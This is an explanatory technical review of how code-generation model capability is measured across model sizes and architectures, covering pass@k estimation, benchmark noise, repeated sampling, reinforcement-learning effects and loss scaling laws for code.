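# Measuring how the capability of code-generation models changes across model sizes and architectures

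## What is being compared, and why is it hard to compare?

Code-generation models are language models that write code from a description, existing code or both. They vary in size and in architecture (the structure of the network). A new model usually beats its predecessor on programming tests, but it is harder to tell how much more it can do. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) wrote in the conclusion of *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* that it had "not been clear how to measure or gauge increasing levels of capabilities" from one model size or architecture to another.

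Khlaaf and colleagues needed to measure what Codex, OpenAI's early code model, could do so that they could analyze its hazards. In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a system could do harm, grade each one for severity and probability, and use the two grades to decide what to do. The method assumes that someone already knows what the system can do, but nobody really knew this about Codex. They therefore first tested the model on specifications of increasing complexity, then used the results to estimate the probabilities.

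One entry in their table concerns people who use Codex to help build aerospace or weapons systems. The severity is graded 1 (catastrophic), but the probability is graded E (improbable) because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. A grade of 1E means that the risk is acceptable once management has reviewed it. At 1D, upper management would have to decide whether to accept the risk, and at 1C, operations would have to stop immediately. A more capable model could raise the probability grade from E to D or C. If a safety team cannot tell how much more capable the next model is, it has to start its grading again each time.

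### How a code model learns

A language model processes text and code as tokens, short chunks such as a word, part of a word or a run of spaces. An ordinary model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, N.

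Codex shows the basic way to build and test a code-generation model. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took OpenAI's general GPT text models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub. They tested the resulting models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems they wrote by hand. Each problem gives the model the opening line of a function and a description of what it should do, and unit tests (small programs that check the output) determine whether the answer works.

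Pretraining is general training on large amounts of text, and fine-tuning is further training on narrower material. Many developers now add reinforcement learning, commonly rewarding the model for programs that pass unit tests (*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, 2025). Frontier code models also get a middle stage, "midtraining," which *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) puts at hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of agents at work. Alibaba's Qwen team reports using trillions of tokens for its model in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026).

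Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in FLOP. For a plain network, a rule of thumb gives

C ≈ 6ND

where D is the number of training tokens. Running one token through the network costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters costs about four more. For the largest Codex, N is 12 billion and D is 100 billion, so C is about 6 × (1.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1 × 10¹¹), or 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That covers only the training on code. The pretraining of the GPT model underneath comes on top.

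### Dense, sparse, recurrent, diffusion

A dense transformer uses all its parameters to process each token, and a mechanism called attention lets each token draw directly on every token before it. Qwen3-32B, for example, is a dense transformer with 32 billion parameters.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, called the active parameters. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters and activates 3 billion per token. For such a model, N in 6ND is the number of active parameters.

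Recurrent models compress all earlier input into a fixed-size memory, which greatly reduces computation on long inputs but loses some detail. Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers. For example, Qwen3.8-27B has 48 recurrent layers and 16 full-attention layers, according to *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026).

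Diffusion models start from a noisy sequence and refine all of it over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026) names Mercury, Seed Diffusion and Gemini Diffusion as large or commercial systems of this type.

These designs make a model's "size" ambiguous. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is both a mixture of experts and a hybrid. It has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, plus another 51 billion in lookup tables stored outside the main processor's memory. Its size could defensibly be given as 6 billion, 125 billion or 176 billion parameters.

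### What a model can do and what a test shows

A model's capability is what it can do under good conditions, which can differ from how well it did on a particular test. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The paper's running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room he gets vases wrong, but he still has the skill. He could also get a perfect score without the skill if he had seen those vases before and memorised the labels. Similarly, a code model can score below its capability because of the prompt, the sampling method or the tools it has, and above it if solutions to the test problems were in its training data.

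The way models are tested can greatly change how they compare. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters solved 24.7% of a set of LeetCode problems at first and 72.1% after ten rounds of feedback from tests it generated itself. A newer model with 397 billion parameters went from 67.0% to 74.0% under the same procedure. The gap between the models shrank from about 42 percentage points to about 2, although neither model's parameters changed. A comparison based only on first attempts would therefore suggest a much larger improvement between generations.

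On BigCode, another benchmark in the same experiment, feedback lowered the scores of all four models, and Qwen3-Coder-Next lost almost six points. Good conditions differ by task and by model, so evaluators have to find them in each case.

A single pass rate also doesn't distinguish between tasks a model can't solve and tasks it solves only sometimes. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of two models that attempt ten tasks four times each. The first solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. The second solves nine tasks at least once, but none of them on all four attempts. The second model can solve more tasks, but it can't be relied on for any of them. Under a definition like Harding and Sharadin's, which requires reliable success, it is not obvious which model is more capable.

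### Why a higher score is hard to read

Even in a fair test, a bigger model may win for reasons other than its size, because size rarely changes alone. The 12-billion-parameter GPT model solved none of the HumanEval problems with one try at each. Codex, which has the same architecture and number of parameters but was fine-tuned on code, solved 28.8%, and a version further fine-tuned on correct standalone functions solved 37.7%. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-Neo, whose training data was mostly ordinary text. With 2.7 billion parameters, it solved 6.4%, fewer than a Codex model with 85 million parameters.

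Even the formatting of the training data can change a model's score. When the Qwen team had an older model rewrite web pages into clean text before training Qwen3-Coder-Next on them, the score on the EvalPlus coding test rose from 54.4 to 63.1. Between product generations, many things change at once. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a new architecture, a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), about a third of its predecessor's active parameters and about a third of its training tokens. By the 6ND estimate, it used about a ninth of the compute, yet the team reports that it beats its predecessor on eight of fourteen benchmarks and trails by at most 2.6 points on the rest. These are the developer's own results, but if they are even roughly right, inferring the two models' relative capability from size or compute would have been badly wrong.

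Nobody has shown that a percentage point on HumanEval represents the same difference in capability everywhere on the scale. Between the Codex models with 2.5 billion and 12 billion parameters, the pass rate with one try per problem rises from 21.4% to 28.8%, a gain of about 7.5 points. With a hundred tries, where a single success is enough, it rises from 59.5% to 72.3%, a gain of 12.8 points. The improvement is larger in points with a hundred tries but smaller as a ratio, since the larger model solves 35% more problems than the smaller one with one try and only 22% more with a hundred. These are the same two models on the same 164 problems, and the data do not settle which figure is the increase in capability. Near the top of the scale, scores can even fail to rank models by capability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when differences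 in score no longer separate models of different capability.

Comparing architectures is also hard because the better design at one scale may not be the better design at another. There is little direct evidence on this. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained a left-to-right model and a diffusion model on the same 50 million tokens of simple stories for 20,000 steps, or about six and a half passes over the data. The left-to-right model learned faster, but by step 14,000 it had begun to overfit (to memorise its training text and get worse at predicting new text). The diffusion model was still improving when the run ended. The experiment was tiny and did not involve code, but a comparison that stopped early would have missed this difference.

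The Qwen team saw something similar in a far more serious setting, where one simplification of their network barely increased prediction error during pretraining but did damage as training went on. They had also compared three architectures in a 25-billion-parameter model before choosing the recurrent hybrid for the full-size one. The hybrid had the best average over nine benchmarks and a clear lead on MultiPL-E, which tests code in many programming languages, but it came last of the three on EvalPlus. The small models cannot show whether either result would hold at five times the size.

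The last obstacle is that the developers of the leading models now generally keep their sizes secret. OpenAI is among them, though in 2021 it published results for eight sizes of Codex, from 12 million to 12 billion parameters. Outsiders can score these leading models but cannot plot the scores against N or calculate 6ND without guessing. Careful studies of size therefore rely on older models and on families like Qwen whose developers release the parameters, and their findings may not hold for frontier models. Harding and Sharadin make a similar complaint about the hidden software around commercial models, which outside testers cannot hold constant.

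### Three things a measure could be for

Choosing between two models requires a ranking. Judging whether progress has sped up requires a scale on which the same difference in score means the same thing this year as it did last year. Planning safeguards requires a prediction of what the next model will do before it exists. There is no good reason to expect one number to serve all three purposes, though people tend to use one that way.

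Even ranking is difficult, because two benchmarks of the same skill can put the same submissions in a different order. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two benchmarks that both test whether AI agents can make existing code run faster. Eight submissions appear on both, which makes 28 pairs, and the two leaderboards order 9 of those pairs differently. Rescoring one benchmark's results with a rule modelled on the other's reduced that to 6.

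A measure that is easy to predict can also fail to rank models correctly by capability. Loss, a model's average error in predicting each token of text it has not seen, often falls smoothly as models grow, which makes it attractive for forecasting. But when the Qwen team enlarged one of the lookup tables in their design, loss kept falling while task scores levelled off, so even an accurate forecast of loss could have led to an overestimate of the model's task performance.

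Distances in capability may be the hardest to measure. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nine benchmarks for agents, which are models run inside a scaffold (software that gives them tools and repeated turns). A harder set of tasks or a worse scaffold can lower every model's score by the same amount without changing the ranking. On all nine benchmarks the scores were less reproducible than the rankings, and on several their reliability stayed close to zero however many tasks Hardy and colleagues assumed. They present this part of the analysis as illustrative. It still matters for a hazard table like the one for Codex, where the decision depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold, which a ranking alone cannot show.

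## What does a pass rate show when a model gets larger?

The usual measure of a code model is its pass rate, the share of problems for which its programs pass the tests. Within a family of models that differ only in size, the pass rate usually gives a clear ranking, but it is much less informative about how much the models differ in capability.

### Why evaluators run the code

Evaluators used to score generated code mainly by comparing it with a reference solution. A common score, BLEU, measures how many short runs of tokens two texts share. BLEU works badly for programs. Renaming every variable in a correct program lowers its score, even though the program still does the same thing. Changing one "<" to "<=" can break the program but barely change the score.

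Chen and colleagues checked this on the output of the 12-billion-parameter Codex. For four randomly chosen HumanEval problems, they plotted the BLEU scores of working and failing programs separately, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) likewise found little correlation between the average BLEU score on a problem and the share of programs that solved it. A larger model could therefore score higher on BLEU without solving any more problems. Similarity scores still have minor uses. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) monitors CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU that also compares program structure, as a smooth signal during training, but never uses it to choose a model.

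Tests miss errors too. One problem from Austin and colleagues asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character. Every solution from their best model removed all the occurrences and still passed, because no test used a string with more than two occurrences. When they wrote harder tests for 50 problems, the number the model solved fell from 33 to 29. The error from weak tests is real, but far smaller than the error from judging programs by their wording.

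### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes a problem's tests, averaged over all the problems. If one sample solves a problem with probability p, then k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Evaluators don't know p and have to estimate from samples. They could generate k programs and see whether any of them passes, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated

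pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs in which every program failed. Any such group is a fair set of k tries, so it has probability (1 − p)ᵏ of containing only failures. Averaging over all the groups keeps that expected value and removes much of the luck. The estimator is therefore unbiased, which means that over many repetitions of the experiment it averages out to the true pass@k.

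Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and two pass. For k = 5, C(8, 5) = 56 of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Putting the observed pass rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. This result is lower because it amounts to drawing with replacement, which lets one failed program count as several failed tries.

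The naive figure would be exactly right if p were known to be 0.2. But when p = 0.2, ten samples contain two passing programs only on average, and often contain none, one or four. Because the formula is curved, low counts lower the naive estimate more than high counts raise it. Averaged over all possible counts, the naive estimate is 0.59, while the unbiased estimate is 0.67, the true value.

The best sampling temperature also depends on k. At a higher temperature, the software picks less probable tokens more often, so the programs vary more. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. Variety helps pass@100 because only one of the hundred programs has to work. Using one temperature for every k will therefore understate at least one of the scores.

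### Two early size series

Chen and colleagues' results for the eight sizes of Codex on the 164 HumanEval problems are still a useful example, though the models are long out of date:

| Parameters | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| 25 million | 3.2% | 7.1% | 12.9% |
| 42 million | 5.1% | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| 85 million | 8.2% | 12.8% | 22.4% |
| 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
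| 679 million | 16.2% | 25.7% | 41.0% |
| 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

Each model beats every smaller one at all three values of k. Chen and colleagues wrote that pass@1 and pass@100 appear to follow a sigmoid, or S-curve, in the logarithm of the number of parameters. The simplest such curve is

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + b log₁₀ N

where s is the score, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are fitted constants. The left-hand side is called the log-odds of the score. On this curve, every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same amount, b, to the log-odds. (The curve is nearly flat close to zero, which is one reason a skill can seem to appear suddenly as models grow.)

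The pass@100 column comes fairly close to this pattern. A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 1.3 to the log-odds between 12 million and 300 million parameters, and about 0.95 between 300 million and 12 billion. For pass@1, the increases are about 1.4 and then 0.6, so the simple curve fits badly. The plots look roughly sigmoid, but these eight points don't establish that pass rates follow a sigmoid in general.

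Austin and colleagues ran a similar series at Google, with models from 244 million to 137 billion parameters. They wrote a benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), with 974 short Python tasks that an entry-level programmer should be able to solve. They tested the models on 500 of these tasks, with three example tests in each prompt and 80 sampled programs per task. The models had trained on general web text, which contained some code but did not specifically include source files.

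The share of problems solved by at least one of the 80 programs rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, reaching about 60% for the largest model. This is consistent with the Codex result, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight and no straight line can continue past 100%. Fine-tuning on 374 problems added about 10 percentage points at most model sizes.

The share of all sampled programs that were correct, which is pass@1 at one fixed temperature, also rose with size, but less regularly. For the largest model it was only about 15% to 17%, since many of the problems it solved had just one or two correct programs out of 80. The share of problems solved at least once gives a smoother trend, but it doesn't measure how often the model's code works.

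### How large is one gain?

Between 300 million and 12 billion parameters, a fortyfold increase, Codex improved by the following amounts:

| Measure of the gain | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 13.2% to 28.8% | 36.3% to 72.3% |
| Percentage points | 15.6 | 36.0 |
| Ratio of scores | 2.19 | 1.99 |
| Share of failures removed | 18% | 57% |
| Increase in log-odds | 0.98 | 1.52 |

The gain in pass@100 is larger than the gain in pass@1 in percentage points but smaller as a ratio, as it was in the step from 2.5 billion to 12 billion parameters. Measured by the share of failures removed, the gain in pass@100 is about three times the gain in pass@1.

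Pass@1 and pass@100 differ because they give weight to different problems. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that the largest Codex solves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per try. With a hundred tries, it is almost certain to solve the first two and has about a 39% chance of solving the third. If a better model doubled the third probability to 0.01, pass@1 on that problem would rise by half a percentage point, but pass@100 would rise by 24 points, to 63%. Raising the first probability from 0.9 to 1 would add ten points to pass@1 on that problem and almost nothing to pass@100. So pass@1 mostly reflects how reliably a model solves the problems it can already solve, while pass@100 mostly reflects how many hard problems it can solve at all.

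Log-odds fit the intuition that eliminating nearly all the remaining failures is harder than eliminating a fifth of them. A rise from 89% to 99% adds about 2.5 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4. The change is also the same size whether one counts successes or failures, unlike the two ratios in the table. But log-odds still depend on k, and when a score is averaged over easy and hard problems, the change in its log-odds may not match the change on any single problem. Without a model of how difficult each problem is, log-odds offer little beyond a more sensible scale than points near 0% and 100%.

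Pass@100 can also overstate how useful a model is in practice, because it assumes that someone can pick out the working program, usually by running the tests. When the version of Codex fine-tuned on standalone functions generated 100 programs per problem, choosing among them by unit tests solved 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%. A user without tests would get a result much closer to the second figure.

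### How much of a gap is noise?

A different set of 164 problems of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. If a model gets one try per problem, the standard error of its score s on M problems is

SE = √(s(1 − s) / M)

For a score of 28.8% on 164 problems this is about 3.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 36%.

For Codex, 3.5 points is an upper limit, because Chen and colleagues averaged over many programs per problem. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance s(1 − s) into prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same problem, and data noise, which comes from some problems being harder than others. Averaging removes most of the prediction noise but not the data noise.

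If the scores of two models are treated as independent, the difference between them is less certain than either score. The Codex models with 2.5 billion and 12 billion parameters differ by about 7.5 points in pass@1. The standard error of that difference could be as high as 4.8 points, so the gap would have to exceed about 9 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. On this calculation, the gain from a nearly fivefold increase in size might have been due to chance.

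But the two models attempted the same problems, so a paired comparison is possible. The evaluator subtracts one model's result from the other's on each problem and then averages the differences. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so the covariance is positive, and subtracting it removes much of the random variation from the choice of problems. In Wang's worked example for HumanEval, with models that score around 50%, an unpaired difference has to reach about 11 points to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging over many samples lowers it to between 2 and 4. By that standard, the 7.5-point gap is probably real. Confirming it would require both models' results on every problem, not just their averages.

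Reducing the noise that comes from a test's choice of problems takes more problems, not more runs of the same ones. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) reports repeated HumanEval runs for two models at a temperature of 2.0. The standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points for one model and 2.0 for the other. The second model needed 67 complete runs to narrow its 95% interval to a width of one point, and that interval covers only the variation in the model's answers to those 164 problems. In *CRUXEval* (2024), a code-reasoning benchmark, the choice of problems contributed about 1.5 points of noise to a model's score at 800 problems, while sampling from the model contributed only about 0.2. *CRUXEval* uses 800 problems, about five times as many as HumanEval, because its developers estimated that Code Llama with 34 billion parameters would reliably beat the version with 13 billion at that size.

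Wang finds that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. Pairing cancels much of the data noise but none of the prediction noise. Error bars for these two kinds of noise don't account for the choice of prompt. In Austin and colleagues' experiment, the largest model solved 60% of the problems with one set of worked examples in the prompt, but scored far lower with many other sets.

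### What more tries add

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how far pass rates rise when models get up to 10,000 tries. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B model went from 0.02% with one try to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, where a model has to fix real issues in software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one try to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. But all eight models in the Pythia family, which had seen less code in training, solved no CodeContests problems even with 10,000 tries.

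For many models and tasks, Brown and colleagues could approximate the curve by

pass@k ≈ exp(−a k⁻ᵇ)

where a and b are positive constants for each model and benchmark. This is odd at first sight, because on any single problem the chance of failure, (1 − p)ᵏ, shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slower average to a tail of very hard problems. As k grows, the model quickly finishes off the easy problems, and the ones with tiny values of p make up more and more of the remaining failures. If success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the average failure rate after k tries would be

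∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1 / (k + 1)

which is 10% after nine tries and 1% after 99. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the exponent b depends on how densely the problems crowd towards p = 0. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) reaches a similar explanation from a mixture of easy and difficult problems. The steepness of the curve is therefore a joint property of the model and the benchmark, and a steep curve on one benchmark need not be steep on another.

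Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family have curves of similar shape when k is on a logarithmic axis, with the better models' curves shifted to the left. This suggests that the effect of size can also be expressed as how many times as many tries the smaller model needs. By rough interpolation between three points in the Codex table, the 2.5-billion-parameter model needs about 3.4 tries to match one try by the 12-billion-parameter model and about 30 to match ten, which is roughly three times as many in both cases. The 300-million-parameter model needs about 34 tries to match the largest model's one. "About three times as many tries" is easier to interpret than "7.5 points better", and here it holds at more than one value of k.

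Each try by a larger model also takes more computation. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters the same total computation for generating answers, the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests, but the smaller model did better on three sets of mathematics problems. Comparing models at the same number of tries, k, therefore doesn't show which is better for the same amount of computation.

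### When two models change places

In the Codex table, the ranking of model sizes stays the same as k grows, but models that differ in other ways sometimes change rank. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) collects published HumanEval scores in which Meta's LLaMA-65B trails the largest Codex on pass@1 (23.7% to 28.8%) but leads it on pass@100 (79.3% to 72.3%). The scores come from different laboratories, and the seven-point gap at k = 100 is within the noise of an unpaired comparison, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking changes.

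*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) contains a formula that shows when a change of rank is possible. Let G(t) be the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least t on one try. Then

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − t)ᵏ⁻¹ G(t) dt

Every value of t has the same weight when k = 1, but when k = 100, more than 99% of the weight lies below t = 0.05. At k = 100, a model that solves a problem one time in ten therefore scores almost the same on it as one that solves it every time. If one model's G is at least as high as another's at every t, its pass rate is at least as high at every k. Two models can therefore change rank only if their G curves cross, for example when one solves fewer problems but solves them more reliably. Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that the ranking can change no more times than the curves cross.

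Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers might produce this pattern, because it can make a model more reliable on problems it already solves some of the time. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models solved more problems when given one try at each, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds of tries. The main evidence is from mathematics, and the researchers report the same trend on three code benchmarks. They conclude that the training made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

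After reinforcement learning, a model can evidently keep its lead over its starting model as the number of tries grows, at least on code and within the numbers of tries tested. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model stayed about 10% ahead of its starting model on the LiveCodeBench v6 programming benchmark from one try to 1,024. In a follow-up, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the gain on a mathematics contest fell from 8.3% with eight tries to 1.2% with 128, but the gain on LiveCodeBench v6 was still 5% with 128 tries.

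Some of the reported crossings may also be noise. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) applied a paired test to nine public models trained with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics problems. The test requires clear evidence that the trained model leads at some smaller k and trails at some larger one. At the usual limits on answer length, only one model narrowly met this requirement, and it no longer did after a correction for testing several models.

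The limit on answer length could change whether a trained model appeared to fall behind its starting model as the number of tries, k, increased. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, there was no such reversal with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an unconvincing one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000. At the shortest limit, 30.6% of the starting model's answers were cut off, compared with 12.2% of the trained model's, and an answer cut off before its conclusion counted as wrong. With a 32,000-token limit and 1,060 new problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model somewhere between 11 and about 60 tries. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no such loss within 128 tries. Successive code models often differ in both size and reinforcement learning, so a ranking at one value of k, or at one length limit, may not hold at another.

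## How does prediction error on code fall with size and data?

Loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, needs no test problems. An evaluator takes code from outside the model's training data, runs the model over it, and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

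Loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A loss of 0.5 nats means the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of e^−0.5, or about 61%.

Loss changes smoothly because it depends on the probability the model gives each correct token. If a larger model gives the correct token a probability of 40% instead of 30%, its loss falls, even if it still writes a different token and fails the test. An evaluator can also average loss over millions of tokens, so chance affects the result much less than on a benchmark of 164 problems.

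Averaging loss over tokens can obscure errors that break a program. Suppose one token in a 100-token function decides whether the function works. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9 will get the function wrong far more often, but its loss on the function will be only 0.006 nats per token higher.

### The Codex fit

Chen and colleagues measured the loss of their Codex models on Python files that they had held out from training, and fitted

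L = (N / 5.92×10⁷)^−0.13

where N leaves out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers the network works with. Ten times the parameters multiply the loss by 10^−0.13, or about 0.74. Doubling the parameters takes off about 9%, and halving the loss takes about 200 times as many.

The formula predicts that loss falls by 38%, from about 0.81 to 0.50, as model size grows from 300 million to 12 billion parameters. Over the same range, pass@1 on HumanEval slightly more than doubled. Pass rates are less regular than the formula, in which the same ratio of sizes always gives the same ratio of losses. But equal ratios of loss do not necessarily mean equal gains in capability, and neither do equal percentage-point increases in pass rate.

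The formula also leaves out the amount of data. Its value falls towards zero as N grows, which can't be right for new code, because no model can always predict what a programmer will call the next variable.

### Adding data to the formula

The usual remedy for both problems is the Chinchilla law, named after a 2022 language model:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having finite data. The exponents a and b set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

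Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted this law to 117 models that they trained on code alone. They combined nine model sizes with 13 amounts of data, from 2 to 128 billion tokens. The sizes run from 0.2 billion to 3.18 billion parameters, although the abstract gives the upper end as 3.8 billion. All the models have the same dense transformer design. The result was

L = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983

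For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the three terms are about 0.219, 0.023 and 0.040, which add up to 0.282. Ten times as many parameters would cut the middle term to a third, while ten times as much data would only halve the last term.

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade one against the other, because C ≈ 6ND. The loss is lowest where a 1% increase in N and a 1% increase in D would help equally, which happens when

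aA/N^a = bB/D^b

Solving this together with C ≈ 6ND shows that the best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)), or about C^0.38 and C^0.62 with Luo and colleagues' exponents. Data should therefore grow faster than the model, and the best number of tokens per parameter rises about 1.7-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. The standard Chinchilla advice for natural language is roughly 20 tokens per parameter at any compute budget.

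### What the Farseer law changes

In the Chinchilla law, extra data helps a small model and a large one by exactly the same amount. *Predictable Scale* (2025) drops this assumption in a formula called the Farseer law, which has the shape

L = f(N) + g(N) × D^(−h(N))

Here f, g and h are all functions of model size. Luo and colleagues' fit for code is

f(N) = exp(−0.0047 N^0.239 − 0.8188)

g(N) = exp(62.8936 N^−0.0614 − 14.0414)

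h(N) = exp(−0.0209 N^0.1943 − 0.1826)

By this fit, going from 50 to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.008 for a model with 0.2 billion parameters and by about 0.012 for one with 3.2 billion. The Chinchilla fit gives a drop of 0.009 for both.

The Farseer law has nine constants to adjust and the Chinchilla law five, so it is no surprise that it fits the 117 runs a little better (an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%). A fairer test is whether it can predict new runs. Luo and colleagues trained three more models, with the same compute but different splits between size and data:

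| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Measured loss | Farseer prediction | Chinchilla prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 | 0.2593 | 0.2657 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 | 0.2535 | 0.2623 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 | 0.2558 | 0.2629 |

The Farseer predictions are closer in every row, and the error in the middle row is only 0.12%. That row also has the lowest loss, as the Farseer law predicted. So a model with 2.27 billion parameters predicts code better than one with 6.37 billion trained with the same compute.

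But the best split beats the split with 20 tokens per parameter by only 1.2%, with one run of each. Both laws also predicted that 424 tokens per parameter would beat 20, but 20 did better. These runs used only about twice the compute of the largest model in the fit, so they are a fairly weak test of extrapolation.

The Chinchilla fit has an error floor of 0.2193, while the Farseer fit falls almost to zero. Luo and colleagues defend the lower limit by pointing out that a prefix of several thousand tokens almost never occurs twice in a training corpus, so in that corpus the next token is fully determined. I think this argument applies to memorising a finite corpus, not to predicting new code. Because both formulas fit to within about 1% but imply different limits, we can't use them to determine how much room for improvement is left.

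### Mixing code with ordinary text

Luo and colleagues repeated all 117 runs with two mixtures, one with 70% code and 30% natural language and the other with the proportions reversed. They compared models by the number of code tokens each was trained on. In the fitted curves for a model with 31.6 million parameters, both mixtures were better than pure code when code was scarce, and the 70% code mixture remained better up to nearly 300 code tokens per parameter. At 173 million parameters the advantage had almost disappeared, and at 0.94 billion pure code was better throughout.

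The smallest model they trained had 0.2 billion parameters, so the advantage for tiny models is extrapolated from the curves, not measured. The result at 0.94 billion parameters is firmer. The mixed models had seen the same code plus much other text, but predicted code less well. Chen and colleagues had found something similar with Codex. Starting from a model pretrained on ordinary text made training converge faster but did not improve the final result, possibly because they had so much code.

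Natural language may still be useful to a code model despite both results. Most programming tasks begin with a description in English, and loss on source files barely measures whether a model understands that description.

### Seven languages, seven curves

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code* (a different paper with the same main title), fitted the Chinchilla law to seven programming languages separately. For each language they trained models of ten sizes, from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters, on six amounts of data, from 2 to 64 billion tokens. That makes 420 runs. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* gives the fitted values:

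| Language | Size exponent | Data exponent | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 0.321 | 1.350 | 0.288 |
| Java | 0.447 | 1.129 | 0.397 |
| Rust | 0.643 | 1.297 | 0.397 |
| Go | 0.845 | 1.149 | 0.414 |
| TypeScript | 0.439 | 1.303 | 0.518 |
| JavaScript | 0.692 | 1.247 | 0.554 |
| Python | 0.221 | 1.217 | 0.566 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the order of the irreducible losses to how much freedom each language allows. C# has strict types and standard conventions, while Python programmers can write the same thing in many ways. This explanation is plausible, but the losses are averaged over tokens, and boilerplate also lowers a language's average because its tokens are easy to predict.

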